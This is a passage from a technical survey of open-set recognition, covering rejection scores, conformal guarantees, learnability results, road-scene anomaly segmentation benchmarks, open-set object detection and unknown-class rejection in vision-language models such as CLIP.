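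Erlygin and colleagues measure the ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if all the errors come first and 0 if the order is random. On IJB-C, a collection of face images, with a threshold that accepted 20% of unknown people, MPRisk scored 0.91, compared with 0.73 for HolUE, an earlier method from the same group. MPRisk scored only 0.31 with equal weights, so most of its success came from tuning the weights. Logistic regression, trained on the same validation errors with a larger set of features, also scored 0.91.

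Results on text were more mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* adapts HolUE to text and separates two sources of error: a request can fall between two intents, such as ordering a car and asking about traffic, or its wording can be so unclear that its features are unreliable. On CLINC150, a set of chatbot requests with 150 known intents, HolUE scored 0.73, which is 40% higher than the 0.52 scored by a weak baseline that measures only text quality. In the later comparison by Erlygin and colleagues, at a threshold that accepted 10% of unknown requests, MSP scored 0.68, HolUE 0.69 and MPRisk 0.71.

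HolUE beat MPRisk by 0.77 to 0.66 on questions from Yahoo Answers at the same acceptance rate. Nearly all the errors were rejections of known topics, a type of error HolUE handles especially well. Its results may be less stable than these figures suggest. On DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia articles, HolUE scores 0.85 in the first paper but 0.52 at the 10% acceptance rate in the second.

### A guarantee for known inputs

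Conformal prediction turns the 95% rule into a statement with a proof. With $n$ held-out known inputs $x_i$, a new input gets the p-value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and the system rejects it if $p(x) \le 0.05$. With 99 held-out images, this means rejecting a new image if its score is among the five lowest of the 100. If the new image is known and comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%. This holds for any score and any network, as long as the held-out images played no part in training.

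The 5% rejection rate is an average over possible held-out sets, so a particular set may give a threshold that rejects 8% of known inputs. The proof also assumes that the held-out and new known inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the held-out photographs were taken during the day and the new ones at night, the system may reject far more than 5% of known inputs.

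An open-set classifier can compute a separate p-value for each class, using only that class's held-out images. It keeps every label with a p-value above 0.05 and returns "unknown" if none remains. When an image shows a cat, the classifier drops the label "cat" at most 5% of the time, and the same limit holds for every other class, however rare.

Very small classes make the method fail in a different way. With only ten held-out cat images, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so "cat" stays on the list for every image and the system never returns "unknown". Avoiding this requires at least 19 held-out images per class.

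The proof makes no assumptions about unknown inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. If raccoons score as high as cats, the system can accept almost every raccoon without violating the guarantee.

### Can known examples be enough?

More known examples show more precisely where the known classes are, but they may not solve this problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when they do. The paper calls the task learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known examples, approaches the lowest error that its set of classifiers allows as the number of those examples grows. The same rate must hold for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration.

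With no restriction on those combinations, the task is not learnable for any useful set of classifiers. Overlap between known and unknown classes is enough to cause failure. Suppose a known mushroom and an unknown one look identical. If 1% of the inputs are unknown, the best system accepts every input and is wrong 1% of the time. If 90% are unknown, the best system rejects every input. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which system to produce.

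Ruling out overlap isn't sufficient either. Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable under three conditions:

1. The set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility.
2. For every possible input, at least one classifier in the set rejects it.
3. The classifiers can accept regions with infinitely many inputs, or at least with no upper limit on their number.

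Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet all three. For large enough fully connected networks, the task without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet that condition, but this helps very little. There are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. If we assume only that known and unknown classes share no images, any image absent from the training data could belong to an unknown class, so only images already seen are safe to accept.

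AUROC avoids the problem of the unknown mix, but Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of this work.

The positive results need stronger assumptions. If the known data has finitely many possible distributions and the inputs are bounded, the task is learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that could accompany them. The mushroom example violates this compatibility condition, because accepting the mushrooms is best for one group and rejecting them is best for the other.

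A gap between known and unknown inputs also helps. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers only whether an input is known or unknown, and assumes that known and unknown inputs are always more than a distance $g$ apart. Its procedure accepts an input only if no unknown class consistent with the training data could contain it, which here means accepting everything within $g$ of a training example.

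If known inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, the training examples are at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and $g$ is 0.3, the system accepts everything from −0.2 to 1.2. Unknown inputs must lie below −0.3 or above 1.3, so the system rejects them all. Without the example at 0.5, it would wrongly reject known inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, but more training data would eventually correct such errors. If the true gap is only 0.1, the system will accept an unknown class at 1.15 no matter how much more training data it gets.

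This is a bounded region around the training data, much as Scheirer and colleagues wanted, but the guarantee comes from the assumed gap. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that without the gap or some other extra assumption, the task can be unlearnable, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary with the distribution. With the gap, a single sample size works for all distributions only if the spread of the known inputs is also bounded. A large gap is least plausible for near-known unknowns.

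### A guarantee for unknown inputs

Unlabelled data from actual use can replace the assumption of a gap. In 2018, Liu and colleagues gave a detection guarantee for a developer who has a clean set of known inputs, an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown ones, and an upper bound on the share of unknowns in the mixture.

If that share is $\pi$, and $A_{\text{known}}$ and $A_{\text{mix}}$ are the acceptance rates in the two sets at some threshold, the acceptance rate for unknown inputs is

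$$A_{\text{unknown}} = A_{\text{known}} - \frac{A_{\text{known}} - A_{\text{mix}}}{\pi}$$

Suppose the system accepts 95% of the clean set and 80% of the mixture, and a fifth of the mixture is unknown. It must then be accepting 20% of the unknown inputs, an estimate that requires no labelled unknowns. The developer can raise the threshold until this estimate is low enough. With enough clean and mixed data, the system will, with high probability, detect at least nearly the required share of unknown inputs.

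An upper bound on $\pi$ is safe as long as the system accepts known inputs more often than unknown ones. In this example, a bound of 40% gives an estimate of 57.5%, so the developer would choose a stricter threshold than necessary. Setting $\pi$ too low is dangerous because it makes the estimate too low. At 17%, the estimate is about 7%, roughly a third of the true rate.

The known inputs in the mixture must also resemble those in the clean set. If a change in lighting means the system accepts only 90% of the known inputs in the mixture, and it accepts 40% of the unknown ones, it still accepts 80% of the mixture. The formula again estimates that it accepts 20% of unknown inputs, which is half the true rate. Future unknown inputs must resemble those in the mixture too, so the guarantee doesn't cover a class that first appears next month.

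The estimate needs a lot of data when unknowns are rare, because the formula divides by $\pi$. If 1% of the mixture is unknown, errors of 0.1 percentage points in each of the two measured rates can shift the estimate by almost 20 points. Measuring a rate of 95% with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 47,500 inputs. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many known inputs the system rejects. If the score separates known and unknown inputs poorly, the system may have to reject most known inputs to detect enough unknown ones.

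## Rejecting unknown objects in road scenes

A driving system has to accept or reject each pixel or object separately, because a street scene may contain an unknown object, such as a lost crate, among familiar cars, kerbs and trees. In semantic segmentation, a network computes logits and softmax probabilities at every pixel and picks a label from a fixed list, usually the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled street photographs. The list has no class for crates, so the network labels every pixel of the crate as road, car or some other known class.

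Even a small error rate produces many false alarms because each image has so many pixels. A Cityscapes image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, so wrongly flagging 1% of it marks about 21,000 pixels. If the crate covers 0.13% of the image, the average in one common test, it has about 2,700 pixels, and the false alarms cover nearly eight times its area.

### What counts as an anomaly

Papers on road scenes call unknown objects anomalies. Their methods give each pixel an anomaly score, which is high for unknown pixels, whereas a rejection score is low for them.

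Lost and Found, an early dataset of small obstacles such as lost cargo, has 112 stereo video sequences and 2,104 annotated frames, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. Chan, Lis and colleagues point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) that the dataset counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. A network would lose credit for correctly labelling a child as a person. *Fishyscapes* (2019) relabels part of Lost and Found and adds a second test, Static, made by pasting foreign objects onto Cityscapes images.

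Chan and colleagues built a benchmark from real photographs and kept the test labels private. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web, with 26 types of anomaly such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles. Anything that clearly fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes is an anomaly, wherever it appears in the image. The obstacle track has 327 images and considers only the road surface, where any object counts as an obstacle, known or unknown. This differs slightly from open-set recognition because known objects count too, but the researchers chose obstacles that are also unknown, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

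The usual measures are average precision (AP) and the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). AP is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all levels of recall. FPR95 here is the share of ordinary pixels that the system flags when it catches 95% of anomalous ones, which differs from its meaning in the image tests described earlier.

The average obstacle-track image has about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. With an FPR95 of 0.8%, the system flags about 2,400 obstacle pixels and 6,500 road pixels, so only 27% of the flagged pixels belong to obstacles.

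### Scoring each pixel

The simplest methods apply MSP or MLS to every pixel. Chan and colleagues found that MSP had an AP of 28.0% on the anomaly track and 15.7% on the obstacle track. One refinement, standardised max logits, accounts for some classes usually having higher logits than others. Suppose road pixels have an average top logit of 12 and pole pixels one of 6, both with a standard deviation of 2. A top logit of 8 is then suspiciously low for a pixel labelled "road" but normal for one labelled "pole".

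Other methods estimate the density of known features and flag pixels whose features fall in sparse regions. A third group trains on outliers by pasting objects from another dataset, such as COCO, onto Cityscapes images. The maximised-entropy method trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on the pasted pixels, much as the entropic open-set loss does for whole images. It reached an AP of 85.5% on the anomaly track and 85.1% on the obstacle track, the best in the original comparison. DenseHybrid combines outlier training with a density estimate and softmax confidence.

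A void classifier instead treats the regions that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled as an extra class. It did better than MSP on the anomaly track (36.8%) but worse on the obstacle track (9.2%).

### Rebuilding the street

A system can also regenerate the scene from its predicted labels and compare the result with the photograph. If the segmentation network labels a crate "road", the generator paints road in its place, and the crate shows up as a difference between the two images. Road inpainting applies the same idea to the road alone.

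On the obstacle track, AP was 37.2% for image resynthesis, 52.6% for inpainting and 70.3% for SynBoost, which also trains on outlier data. All three scored higher than MSP but lower than maximised entropy. A generator rarely reproduces ordinary walls and road markings exactly, so a further network has to learn which differences from the original image matter, and Chan and colleagues identify that network as the limiting part. The extra networks also take time to run. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) consider these methods less suitable for real-time use.

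### False alarms per image

Pixel measures give most weight to large objects. In the anomaly track, one anomaly can cover 40% of an image and another 0.5%, so the first counts 80 times as much. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. If $k$ is a true anomaly, $\hat{K}(k)$ the predicted regions that touch it and $A(k)$ the pixels of other true anomalies that those regions cover, the overlap is

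$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

Suppose one predicted region covers two crates of 100 pixels each and the 10-pixel gap between them. Ordinary intersection over union gives each crate 100/210, or 0.48. The adjusted measure leaves out the other crate's pixels and gives 100/110, or 0.91, because a car has to avoid both crates whether or not the system separates them.

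The next table uses the most lenient setting, in which an anomaly counts as missed if this overlap is 0.25 or less, and a predicted region counts as a false positive if at most a quarter of it lies on true anomalies.

| Method | Anomalies missed, of 262 | False regions per image | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False regions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 204 | 6.8 | 255 | 4.6 |
| Feature density | 107 | 14.4 | 145 | 33.6 |
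| Image resynthesis | 95 | 11.9 | 286 | 2.3 |
| SynBoost | 109 | 10.6 | 133 | 1.1 |
| Maximised entropy | 85 | 4.1 | 136 | 0.5 |

Even the best method missed about a third of the objects. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the benchmark picks each threshold using the test labels and discards very small predicted regions.

### Masks that no class claims

Newer networks such as Mask2Former first propose regions and then classify them. Each of about 100 learned queries $i$ produces a mask $m_i$, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a list of class probabilities $c_i$. An anomaly score for pixel $p$ is then

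$$S(p) = 1 - \max_k \sum_i c_i(k)\, m_i(p)$$

Suppose one query has a probability of 0.98 for "road" and another has 0.95 for "car". On a crate pixel, their masks have values of 0.05 and 0.04, so the support is 0.049 for road and 0.038 for car, and the anomaly score is 0.95. A softmax over the 19 classes can't give all of them such low values.

Mask2Anomaly uses a score of this kind and is trained to separate known from unknown masks. RbA ("rejected by all") flags regions that match no known class. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a region-level F-measure on the obstacle track of 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly and below 12% for MSP and similar scores.

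Because these methods score whole regions, they produce fewer scattered false alarms, but they can also miss a whole object. If the road mask has a value of 0.97 over an entire crate, they miss the crate. Yan and Elger instead look for objects that leave a hole in the road mask. They trace the outline of the road, fill it in, and treat any part that the mask doesn't cover as a candidate. A vision-language model then removes candidates that look like cars or pedestrians.

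### Results in 2025 and 2026

Two papers from 2026 report new best results on different tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that training on pasted objects leads a network to detect unfamiliar texture, so it can miss a familiar object in the wrong place, such as a rubbish bin in the driving lane. They therefore move background objects within Cityscapes scenes onto the road and train on more than 6,000 of these images, along with images with conventionally pasted objects.

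Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, use no outliers. Their method works in four steps:

1. Frozen DINOv3 networks, which learned from images without labels, compute features for each patch of the scene.
2. Flow models estimate how probable the features are under each known class, and improbable patches get high anomaly scores.
3. SAM3, a general segmentation model, divides the image into segments, and the scores are averaged within each one.
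4. SAM3 also finds the regions that match "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and the system lowers their anomaly scores to the minimum.

The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent. UNO combines uncertainty with a learned score for unknown objects, and UEM compares how likely features are under known data and under outlier data.

| Method | Anomaly track, AP / FPR95 | Obstacle track, AP / FPR95 |
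|---|---|---|
| MSP, as tested in 2021 | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| RbA, 2023 | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
| UNO, 2024 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| UEM, 2025 | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| LARAD, July 2026 | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |
| SAFe, September 2026 | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |

The top results are too close to rank with confidence, because LARAD leads UNO by 0.3 points on a track with only 100 images. The papers also report different scores for older methods. RbA's AP on the anomaly track is 94.5% in the SAFe paper but 90.9% in the LARAD paper.

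Training data can matter far more than these differences. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) introduced ISSU, which has its own training images. Delić and colleagues compared methods trained on those images with the same methods trained on Cityscapes. For obstacles in ISSU's static test, FPR95 rose from 1.7% to 68.9% for RbA and from 1.2% to 90.8% for UNO, but only from 1.5% to 1.7% for SAFe. Mask2Anomaly instead improved from 78.5% to 45.8%, which is still poor.

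This stability comes with weaker results on other measures. On ISSU's static anomaly test, after training on Cityscapes, SAFe had a better FPR95 than RbA (16.9% against 80.7%) but a worse AP (32.1% against 56.4%). The two measures can disagree because a method that ranks most anomalous pixels at the top but misses the rest completely can keep a fairly high AP while its FPR95 approaches 100%. SAFe was also worse than UNO at labelling known classes, with an average overlap between predicted and true regions of 52.7%, compared with 68.1%.

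SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres in that time.

### Where the scores go wrong

At an object boundary, such as the edge of a car, the network may give "car" and "road" a probability of 0.5 each, so MSP raises a false alarm along the outline. The mask formula has the same weakness. If both masks have a value of 0.5 and both classes are certain, the highest support is 0.5, so the anomaly score is also 0.5. Adding up the support for all classes would give 1.0, and the pixel would correctly be treated as known.

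*Small, distant objects.* Doubling the distance to a crate cuts its area in the image to about a quarter. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, LARAD had an AP of 77.8%, while PixOOD, an earlier method, reached 93.6%, despite having only 68.9% on the anomaly track. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's result to its reliance on scene layout, which helps less with tiny, isolated obstacles. LARAD's anomaly queries can also directly attend only to patches where a mask score like the one above exceeds 0.1, so they may miss a crate that the original network confidently labels "road".

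Suppressing false alarms can also hide small objects. On the same test, SAFe's segment averaging and suppression raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3%, but FPR95 rose from 2.5% to 11.0%, possibly because SAM3 sometimes includes a small obstacle in the road segment.

A wet or snowy road can be mistaken for an unknown object because its features may be improbable under a model of dry roads. The feature-density method in Chan and colleagues' comparison had an average precision (AP) of 61.7% on Lost and Found, whose recordings closely follow the Cityscapes set-up. On the obstacle track, which has varied surfaces and weather, its AP was 0.8%, compared with about 0.3% for flagging pixels at random. Chan and colleagues left a further 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their experiments because the covariate shift was so large. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025)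 introduced the ComsAmy benchmark to test such conditions.

Both outlier training and Fishyscapes Static paste objects onto Cityscapes images, so a network can score well by detecting signs of pasting. Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 95.2% on Static but 46.0% on Lost and Found, which contains real objects. This gap alone doesn't prove that training on pasted objects caused it, because SAFe, which wasn't trained on outliers, also scored lower on Lost and Found (60.4%, against 97.5% on Static, before its SAM3 steps). The real objects may be harder to find, or pasted ones may look unusual to any model.

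### Why a background class doesn't absorb unknown objects

Object detectors draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. Faster R-CNN, a common design, proposes regions of an image and sorts each into one of the known classes or "background". In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) argue that no dataset can include every kind of object that the background class must cover. An "other" output in image classification has the same weakness. In one of their examples, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, although the picture showed neither.

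Detectors ignore the background probability because it is often higher than the correct class's probability, even for known objects. They instead compare each class's probability with a threshold separately, which also makes unknown objects harder to reject. If an elephant gets 0.6 for background, 0.3 for cow and 0.1 for horse, a detector with a threshold of 0.05 reports both a cow and a horse.

Some detectors first give each box an "objectness" score, which estimates whether it contains any known object. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is also high for many unknown objects. Training images also often contain unlabelled objects from classes that researchers intend to treat as unknown. The detector may learn to treat those objects as background, so they aren't entirely new when they appear in a test.

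### Measuring mistakes in detection

Dhamija and colleagues trained detectors on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and added increasing numbers of COCO images with other objects to the test. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) summarises their results as showing that ordinary tests overestimated how well most detectors perform, and that detectors with a background class handled unknown objects better than the other designs.

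Their measure, wilderness impact, compares precision with and without unknown objects. If $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP_K$ the number of other false detections and $FP_U$ the number of unknown objects detected as known,

$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1 = \frac{FP_U}{TP + FP_K}$$

With 80 correct detections and 20 false ones, precision is 0.80. Another 25 false detections from unknown objects lower it to 0.64, which gives a wilderness impact of 0.25. Papers often report wilderness impact multiplied by 100 and measured at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of known objects. Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that the detector labels as known, 25 in this example.

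Both measures depend on how many unknown objects the test contains. Han and colleagues tested the same Faster R-CNN on 5,000 VOC images plus COCO images with no known objects. Increasing the number of COCO images from 2,500 to 20,000 raised wilderness impact from 9.3 to 32.9 and open-set errors from 6,015 to 48,618. A worse detector can also score better on wilderness impact, because $FP_K$ is in the denominator. With 120 ordinary false detections instead of 20, the impact in the example would fall to 0.125.

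Neither measure credits a detector for finding an unknown object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection (2022)* makes this criticism and raises the question of what should count as an object, for instance whether a car's tyres do. Because most detection datasets leave many objects unlabelled, *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) measures the share of unknown objects a detector finds in a fully annotated dataset.

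### OpenDet step by step

OpenDet, the method of Han and colleagues, adds an "unknown" output to Faster R-CNN and trains it without labelled unknown objects:

1. The detector proposes boxes and computes logits from the angle between each box's features and the class weights, so feature magnitude has no effect.
2. A contrastive loss pulls boxes of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. A memory of 256 examples per class provides varied comparisons.
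3. For the boxes with the least certain labels, a further loss, similar to PROSER's, raises the probability of "unknown" among the outputs other than the correct class.
4. At test time, a box is unknown if that output has the highest probability.

Suppose a detector gives a horse logits of 3 for "horse", 2 for "unknown", 1 for "cow" and 0 for "background". If "horse" is left out of the softmax, the probability of "unknown" is 0.67, which gives a loss of 0.41. OpenDet multiplies this loss by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "horse" in the full softmax, here 0.64. The weight is therefore 0.23. For a horse with a probability of 0.99 it would be 0.01, so examples that the detector classifies confidently have little influence.

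On a test with 20 unknown classes, OpenDet reduced open-set errors from 15,118 to 11,286 and wilderness impact from 18.4 to 15.0, with no loss of precision on known classes. Raising Faster R-CNN's threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 achieved much of the same reduction in errors without a new method, cutting them to 11,941. However, the higher threshold lowered precision on known classes by half a point and didn't improve wilderness impact.

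OpenDet's AP for unknown objects was only 14.9%. It also labels some poorly placed boxes on known objects "unknown", as it might with a box that covers half a horse. Precision on known classes doesn't reflect these false alarms. In *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), the detector also learns new classes once labels for them become available.

### Lidar and evidence from driving

A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it can detect an object sticking up from the road without having a label for it. This could help where cameras struggle. Chan and colleagues found that all their camera methods did poorly on a dataset built for detecting small obstacles with several sensors, including lidar, partly because it contains poorly lit scenes. Naming the object is still an open-set problem with lidar. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (Lyu and Beksi,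 2026) cites work by Cen and colleagues on open-set detection from lidar, and by Li and Dong on open-set segmentation of 3D scenes.

Recorded driving provides more realistic tests than pasted objects. Examples include Lost and Found and the road-scene datasets BDD and IDD, on which *ORDER* tests open-world detectors. But a recording doesn't change in response to the system, so these tests don't measure whether a car would brake in time or brake unnecessarily. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't certify a system for real-world use.

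Benchmarks also contain far more anomalies than an ordinary drive. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains an obstacle, and a system performs as maximised entropy did on the obstacle track. Over 10,000 frames, it would flag about 4,600 false regions and have a 65% chance of detecting the one real obstacle. Many of the false regions would be the same patch of road in successive frames, so there would be fewer separate alarms, but the benchmark's still images can't show how many fewer.

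## Rejection in vision-language models

The developers of a road-scene network choose a fixed list of classes before training. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gets its list as text when it is used. One encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers much like a feature vector. A second encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into an embedding of the same length. Training on captioned images from the web brings the embeddings of matching images and phrases close together. To classify an image, a user supplies a list of class names, called the query set, and the model returns the name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

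CLIP measures closeness by the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image and each name, multiplies it by a scale of about 100, and applies softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

Suppose the query set is "cat" and "dog", and a photograph of a raccoon has similarities of 0.20 and 0.17. The logits are 20 and 17, so CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 would also give 95%, because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

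CLIP has very probably seen raccoons in training, so if it mislabels one because "raccoon" is missing from its list of class names, adding the name would probably fix the mistake. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore redefines an unknown class as one missing from this list, called the query set, whether or not it was in the training data. Under this definition, "raccoon" can be a known class for one user and an unknown class for another, even though both use the same network.

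### Removing the right name

Miller and colleagues tested six classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. They classified each photograph twice, first with all 1,000 class names in the query set and then with the photograph's correct name left out, so every answer in the second round was wrong. They then checked how well a score separated the correct answers in the first round from the answers in the second.

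Both rounds use the same photographs, so a score can't succeed by detecting a different style or resolution. The test is also fairly hard, because a photograph of a hammerhead can still match the names of other sharks.

The table gives precision at a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers, and recall at a threshold strict enough for 95% precision. Both thresholds apply to the softmax probability, except for SigLIP, which scores each name separately. All figures are percentages.

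| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, cosine | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 46.2 | 3.4 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 81.0 | 72.4 | 48.1 | 8.3 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 46.0 | 3.4 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 52.8 | 5.0 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | – | 81.0 | 52.1 | 2.2 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 54.7 | 10.5 |

CLIP's precision of 46.2% is a small improvement on the 38% it would have with no rejection. At the threshold that gives this precision, CLIP still accepts about 69% of the photographs whose correct name is missing. Using the entropy of the probabilities instead of the highest probability raised LanguageBind's precision slightly, to 58.4%. Precision would be higher if unknown images were rarer.

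The cosine column is in effect MLS, since each logit is the similarity times a constant. MLS scored 2 to 9 points below MSP with all five models that allow the comparison. One likely reason is that cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so the logits lack the feature magnitude that helped MLS in ordinary networks. Some images may also be fairly similar to almost any phrase. If a raccoon has similarities of 0.26 and 0.255 to "cat" and "dog", and a real cat has 0.24 and 0.18, the raccoon has the higher cosine score. MSP ranks the two correctly, because the highest softmax probability is 62% for the raccoon and over 99% for the cat.

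This result fits poorly with the view that rejecting unknown classes requires limiting the region accepted as known. A threshold on cosine similarity accepts only images whose embeddings lie within a certain angle of a class name's embedding, much as Scheirer and colleagues wanted. Softmax separated known from unknown classes better, even though it sets no such limit.

Miller and colleagues also found that more accurate classifiers were better at rejection, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary networks. Miller and colleagues measured rejection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises almost automatically with accuracy because a more accurate model contributes more correct answers. AUROC avoids this problem, and the softmax and SigLIP AUROC figures in the table still have a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. The gain is modest, though. LanguageBind is 16 points more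 accurate than CLIP, and its AUROC is only 4 points higher.

### Longer lists and random names

Miller and colleagues tried to make up for missing class names by adding names from WordNet, a database of English words. They chose names related to the ImageNet classes, but not too closely. Accuracy and rejection both got worse as the list grew.

Each extra name gives a known image another chance to match the wrong label and an unknown image another chance of a confident match. If each wrong name had an independent 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, an unknown image would pass 63% of the time with 1,000 names and more than 99% of the time with 5,000.

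Extra names can be more useful if a match with one of them means rejection. Miller and colleagues tried two kinds of these negative queries. One was random strings of letters, such as "braxl", passed through the text encoder. The other was random embeddings with the same mean and spread as those of the real names.

Using 2,500 random strings reduced ImageBind's wrong answers in the second round from 50,000 to 22,872 and raised its precision at 95% recall from 52.8% to 66.1%, but lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%. CLIP benefited much less, because the random strings mostly removed errors that already had low confidence. Random embeddings had almost no effect on CoCa, but using 2,500 of them cut SigLIP's accuracy to 21.1%.

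The area under the precision-recall curve can hide this kind of damage because it covers only the correct answers that remain. For SigLIP, the area rose from 76.2% to 90.1% while accuracy collapsed.

### Choosing better negatives

Several methods replace the random strings with something more informative. ZOC (Esmaeilpour et al., 2022) trains a text generator on image captions, uses it to suggest words for each test image, and adds these words to the query set. If most of the probability goes to the suggested words, ZOC rejects the image. A raccoon is easy to reject if the generator suggests "raccoon", but not if it suggests only "cat" and "fur". ZOC therefore relies on the generator to name objects that the user left out of the class list. It can also reject a real cat if the generator suggests "kitten" and this counts as a different class.

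CLIPN, which Hualiang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second text encoder and learned "no" prompts. For each name, it compares the image with the ordinary phrase and with a phrase meaning that the object is absent. If $p_k$ is the ordinary probability of class $k$ and $q_k$ the probability of "no" for that class, one of its rules gives the unknown class

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_k (1 - q_k)\,p_k$$

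Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "dog", and CLIPN gives an image of a raccoon probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for them, with "no" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying each class probability by one minus its "no" probability gives 0.19 and 0.005, which leaves 0.805 for "unknown". CLIPN needs extra training on captioned images, and it relies on the assumption that the meaning of "no" learned from captions also applies to the user's classes. Most captions obviously don't match a randomly chosen image, so this training may do little to help the model tell a raccoon from a cat.

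In 2024, Jiang and colleagues avoided extra training with NegLabel, which takes thousands of negative labels from WordNet. It selects words that are far from the known names in the text embedding, and uses the known names' share of the total as the score:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{100\,s_k} + \sum_{\text{negative}} e^{100\,s_j}}$$

If one negative label has a similarity of 0.23 to the raccoon, and the others contribute almost nothing, the score is 0.05. CLIP's original probability for "cat" was 0.95.

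NegLabel assumes that an unknown object is closer to some negative label than to every known class name. This is plausible for the usual tests, where the unknown images show plants, scenes and textures, because WordNet has words for nearly all of these. It is less plausible for unknown classes that resemble known ones. If "cat" is a known class, selecting words far from it may leave out "raccoon", the word needed to reject images of raccoons, but selecting closer words would make the system more likely to reject real cats.

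NegRefine, a 2025 successor by Ansari and colleagues, removes proper nouns and subcategory names of the known classes from the list of negative labels. If "dog" is a known class, "beagle" shouldn't count as evidence against it. NegRefine also changes the score to allow for images that match several labels. It still needs a vocabulary that covers the inputs the system will receive.

### Asking a detector for an absent object

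Open-vocabulary detectors compare the names in a query set with regions of an image rather than with the whole image. Some researchers call them open-set detectors because they can find classes that had no labelled boxes in training. Finding those classes is different from rejecting an object whose name isn't in the query set. The ordinary detectors discussed earlier already struggled with objects outside their known classes.

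Miller and colleagues ran seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 COCO images. For each image, they listed only the COCO classes absent from it, so every box was a mistake. The detectors returned between 112,923 and 1,485,600 boxes. These totals exaggerate the problem because they set no minimum score. ViLD and OV-DETR returned exactly 300 boxes per image, and Detic and CORA returned exactly 100, which suggests that an output limit determined these counts.

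The scores were poor too. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at most 21.9% of any detector's accepted boxes were correct. At 95% precision, no detector kept more than 48.5% of its correct detections. ViLD had an AUROC of 97.0%, but its precision at 95% recall was only 7.5%. With 1.5 million wrong boxes and 16,011 correct ones, even a small false positive rate leaves the correct boxes heavily outnumbered.

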